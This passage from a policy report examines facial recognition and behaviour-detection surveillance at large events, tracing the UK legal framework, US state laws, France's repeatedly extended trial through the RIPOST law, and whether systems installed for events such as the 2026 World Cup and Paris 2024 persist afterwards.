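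The law would also apply to public bodies other than the police, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). This matters because, as IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reported, the government is considering live facial recognition for immigration enforcement at transport hubs and public events. Under London's policy, immigration offences can justify putting someone on a watchlist for a crime hotspot, but the rules for events have no such category. If immigration officers start using the cameras at festivals, people without secure status may stay away even if the police are looking only for violent offenders.

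William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, welcomed the plans. But his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality, how the rules will be enforced on businesses, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. The government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before parliament when he made the statement on 17 November.

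### The American patchwork

The United States has no federal law specifically on live facial recognition at events. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, but courts have traditionally given little protection to what people show in public. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's phone location records. Police might therefore also need a warrant to reconstruct a person's movements over many days from a camera network, though probably not to scan a face once at a turnstile.

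State and city laws fill some of the gaps. San Francisco banned its own departments from using facial recognition in 2019. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect face templates, and lets people sue if they don't. The Illinois law does not apply to the police. Portland, Oregon, bans private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public. New York City requires venues to post a sign disclosing the technology, but this rule would not have required Madison Square Garden to admit the lawyers it turned away.

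A fan's rights depend on the city and on whether the police or the stadium runs the camera. None of the American host cities for the 2026 World Cup was in Illinois, so fans could not rely on that state's consent law at any of the stadiums.

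## What stays in place after the event

Civil-liberties groups often argue that governments use big events to introduce surveillance that then becomes permanent. The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net calls this a "strategy of small steps". On the day of the 2026 World Cup final, dos Santos Dias and Ucciferri wrote that surveillance at mega-events "remains in place long after they end", although it was too early to know whether that was true of this tournament.

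Equipment, legal powers and data can each outlast an event, sometimes without the others. For example, a city can keep its cameras after losing the right to run the software. Showing that something lasted also doesn't prove that the event caused it, because the city might have bought the same cameras anyway.

### How France extended its trial to 2030

French public bodies need a specific law before they can run behaviour detection on public streets. Without such a law, a town may not even use the technology to spot people dumping rubbish, according to CNIL. The Olympics law of May 2023 made an exception for events, and the later extensions all amend the same article of that law.

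The law let the trial cover ordinary concerts and matches and run until almost seven months after the Paralympics. Sandra Regol, a Green member of parliament, objected during a debate in the lower house in March 2023. She said she would put the word "experiment" in quotation marks because the bill then covered all kinds of events until December 2024 (Assemblée nationale, 2023). The final law extended the trial by three months.

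| Date | Decision | End of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2023 | The Olympics law starts the trial | 31 March 2025 |
| 24 April 2025 | The Constitutional Council strikes down an extension to March 2027 | 31 March 2025, already past |
| 20 March 2026 | The law on the 2030 Winter Games revives the trial | 31 December 2027 |
| 14 August 2026 | The Council upholds most of the RIPOST security law | 31 December 2030 |

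*Amendement N° 211 (Rect)*, by Pauget, proposed using a bill on transport security to extend the trial to the end of 2027. Parliament adopted a shorter extension, to March 2027, but the Council struck it down. In France an amendment must have at least an indirect link to the original bill. The Council found none, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) recalled in a later submission, even though SNCF and RATP had run much of the trial in their stations. The ruling was procedural and did not assess the software, but it left operators with no legal basis for using the software at events for nearly a year.

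The law on the 2030 Winter Games revived the trial, but only until the end of 2027, more than two years before the French Alps host the Games in February 2030. According to the record of the Assemblée nationale, a supporter of renewal said in committee that the law for Paris 2024 had left too little time to choose and adjust the software, and that the same would happen again unless parliament planned ahead. That is a sensible reason to begin early, but parliament would still have needed another law for the trial to cover the Games.

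Parliament passed the extension four months later, when it adopted the RIPOST bill on 21 July. AMF et France urbaine (2026), two associations representing French towns and cities, described the bill as dealing mainly with everyday disorder, such as the misuse of nitrous oxide, illegal raves and squatting. The extension had dropped out of the bill by early July, and the government restored it through the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N° 907* (2026).

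The Council then struck down several parts of RIPOST, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026), and the rest became law, as Banque des Territoires' *Rodéos, mortiers, protoxyde d’azote, rave parties… la loi Ripost est promulguée* (2026) reported on 1 September. The extension survived. La Quadrature du Net identifies it as article 50 of the promulgated law, and the description of the new places that it quotes is identical to the one in the bill printed by the Assemblée nationale (2026). Operators may now use the software in two further kinds of place:

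- at events other than sports, recreational and cultural ones, if their size or circumstances put them at particular risk
- in and around buildings and other places open to the public that are at particular risk, either permanently or in exceptional circumstances, and that the interior minister has put on a list.

The purpose is still to prevent terrorism or serious harm to people. The government gave an international summit and a tourist site as examples of what it wanted to add. The wording on events is arguably broad enough to cover a large demonstration, which the 2023 law did not cover. In September 2026 the minister's list was still unknown.

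Prefects have not read the risk requirement very strictly so far. La Quadrature du Net points out that they found a sufficient risk at Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain matches. Crowds at these events could be targets, but so could visitors to a large station or shopping centre on an ordinary Saturday.

The bill allowed permits of one month for an event and up to three months, renewable, for a place at exceptional risk. For a place at permanent risk, a permit could last as long as the cameras' own permit, which in France can be five years. La Quadrature du Net's account of the promulgated law mentions only the three-month permits, so it isn't clear whether the longest permits survived the Council's review. If they did, a single decision could cover a tourist site for the rest of the trial, even if no event took place there.

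Another Paris 2024 measure lasted besides the trial. The bill on the 2030 Games also made permanent the security vetting of temporary staff in transport companies, according to a report for the Assemblée nationale.

### Cameras after the 2026 World Cup

The Kansas City bus cameras are an unusual example of the critics' argument because a project linked to the World Cup could start after the visitors had gone home. The transport authority did not install the cameras during the tournament but still planned to do so. Dos Santos Dias and Ucciferri report that civil-rights advocates fear the cameras will then run indefinitely. There seems to be no published account of whether the authority has since installed them.

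Of the 16 host cities, only Vancouver had a clear plan for dismantling equipment, which covered its expanded CCTV. No public record seems to confirm that the city has carried out the plan. Seattle had also added cameras, but it had not published its human rights plan when the tournament began, so residents had no published commitment to hold the city to.

The stadium systems in Boston and Atlanta will probably stay, but they are poor evidence that the World Cup introduced anything. Both projects began well before the tournament, and the owners would have had good commercial reasons to buy the systems even without FIFA.

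Equipment that outlasts an event can still be dropped later. A few months after the 2001 Super Bowl, Tampa's police began using facial recognition from a different supplier in Ybor City, a nightlife district. The Super Bowl may have led to this system, but after two years without an arrest, the police dropped it in 2003 because it didn't work.

In Athens, the cameras stayed after the 2004 Games, and people argued about how the police could use them. The Greek data protection authority allowed the police to use them only to manage traffic. In November 2007 the head of the authority resigned because the police had used them to watch a demonstration. Unlike removing the cameras, limiting their use by law depends on the police respecting the limit.

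### Moscow's cameras and Russia's fan cards

Moscow is often cited as the clearest case of an event leading to mass facial recognition. The police used it to search for suspects at the 2018 World Cup, and a year later they apparently used it with metro cameras to find Nikolay Glukhin. The city began using it on a large scale in January 2020, enforced quarantine with it that spring and extended it across the metro later that year. Since October 2021, metro passengers have been able to pay their fare by facial recognition.

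Moscow announced in September 2017, nine months before the first match of the 2018 World Cup, that it had connected facial recognition to its street cameras. It had been building that camera network for years. The pandemic then gave the authorities a new reason, unrelated to football, to expand the system.

The tournament probably still helped the system expand. The 2017 announcement came during the last year of preparations, and the same Russian company, NtechLab, supplied software for both the World Cup and the city. For a supplier, 180 detentions at a World Cup are a good sales argument. However, no published evidence shows that Moscow would have stopped at a small system without the tournament, so it is safer to say that the event may have sped up an expansion already under way. Russia doesn't seem to have promised to remove anything. The European Court's judgment in Glukhin's case is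 one of the better public sources on how the police used the system.

The Fan ID is a stronger Russian example because its connection to a past event is direct. The government introduced the card for visitors to international tournaments, including the World Cup, and a law of December 2021 made it a requirement for matches in the national league. Many organised supporters boycotted games in protest.

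### What happened to the data

Data has often been easier to get rid of than cameras or powers. London's policy requires the police to delete each watch-list within a day, and Hamburg's police deleted their G20 face database, though only after a long dispute. The French trial left no collection of faces because the software did not identify anyone.

FIFA set deadlines for deleting the face data from its hotel clubs at the 2026 World Cup, but nobody outside FIFA seems to have checked whether it met them. Event organisers could easily settle such doubts by having an independent auditor confirm the deletion and publish the date.

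Deleting the data does little to prevent the next deployment if the rest of the system remains. The London police, for example, can load a new watchlist the following morning. Deletion matters most to someone worried about a record of one particular march, but the prospect of permanent surveillance depends more on the law and the cameras.

### Whether the events were the cause

France provides the best evidence that an event can introduce a lasting legal power. Before the Olympics, the police could not lawfully use this software on crowds in the street, and the 2026 laws built on the power introduced for the Games. A report for the Assemblée nationale examines a separate bill, modelled on the Olympic article, that would let shops use such software against theft. Paul Midy, the member behind that bill, also tried to add its contents to RIPOST, but a joint committee of the two houses rejected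 this.

Surveillance can also spread without an event. La Quadrature du Net reports that many French shops have already installed software from companies such as Veesion that analyses customers' movements, although the CNIL and France's highest administrative court consider it illegal. Shopkeepers wanted the software because of theft, and the Olympics had little influence on their decision.

South Wales Police first used live facial recognition at the 2017 Champions League final and still uses it. In Japan, East Japan Railway appears to have kept using the cameras it introduced for the Tokyo Games, since it changed its criteria for them after the Games had ended. The police in London tried the technology at Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and 2017 with almost no success, but later adopted it anyway. They probably wanted it for other reasons and found the carnival a convenient place to try it.

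These cases also give a biased picture, because researchers and campaigners naturally write about systems that stayed. A fairer test would compare the American host cities of the 2026 World Cup with similar cities that wanted to host and lost, such as Denver, Nashville, Cincinnati and Orlando. Researchers could count the cameras and facial recognition contracts in both groups before the hosts were chosen in 2022 and again a few years after the final. If both groups had bought much the same equipment, the tournament could hardly have been the main cause. No published study seems to have done this.

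### The case for keeping a system

Supporters of keeping a system argue that throwing away working equipment is wasteful. Once a city has paid for cameras, it makes sense to compare only their future costs and benefits, and a camera that costs little to run may be worth keeping even if it was a poor purchase. This doesn't apply to cameras a city has yet to install, as in Kansas City. It is also a weak argument for the French software, since SNCF already owned its cameras and would have kept them anyway. Keeping the software would mainly preserve the work already done to set it up and train staff, which is worth preserving only for the functions that are useful.

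A legislature may also legitimately change its mind about an end date. The French constitution allows experimental laws for a limited purpose and period, and parliament can decide that it needs more time. Elected members debated both 2026 extensions, and opponents could propose removing them, as some did in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. The end date mattered in 2025, when the trial lapsed because parliament had used the wrong bill to extend it. Calling the whole process surveillance by stealth would therefore be unfair.

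The reasons for renewal are harder to defend, because they contradict each other. In the debate on the Winter Games, a supporter said the trial needed more time because the evaluations allowed no definitive conclusions. A few months later, supporters of the RIPOST extension said in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale that the Olympics had demonstrated the software's operational relevance and that they wanted to build on this "positive" record. If the trial is extended after both inconclusive and good results, it is hard to see what result would end it.

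The first version is much closer to the evidence. The official evaluation found the software useful for some functions, such as detecting intrusions, and unreliable for others. According to the Assemblée nationale (2026), an opponent quoted similar findings in February 2026, including "variable" performance and uncertain results for crowd movements. Nothing suggests that new evidence appeared between the March law and the July vote.

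In support of RIPOST, the government argued that it would learn more by testing the software more often and in more varied places. This is partly reasonable, since the software was hard to judge during the Olympics with so many police present, and a year at a busy tourist site could well produce better figures. But the RIPOST article sets no minimum performance and doesn't require anyone to stage incidents to see what the software misses. It only moves the deadline for the government's next evaluation from 2027 to 2030.

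The trial still had 17 months to run when parliament voted in July 2026 to extend it. It would have been better for operators to spend a year testing each function with staged incidents, and for parliament then to extend the trial only for the functions that worked.
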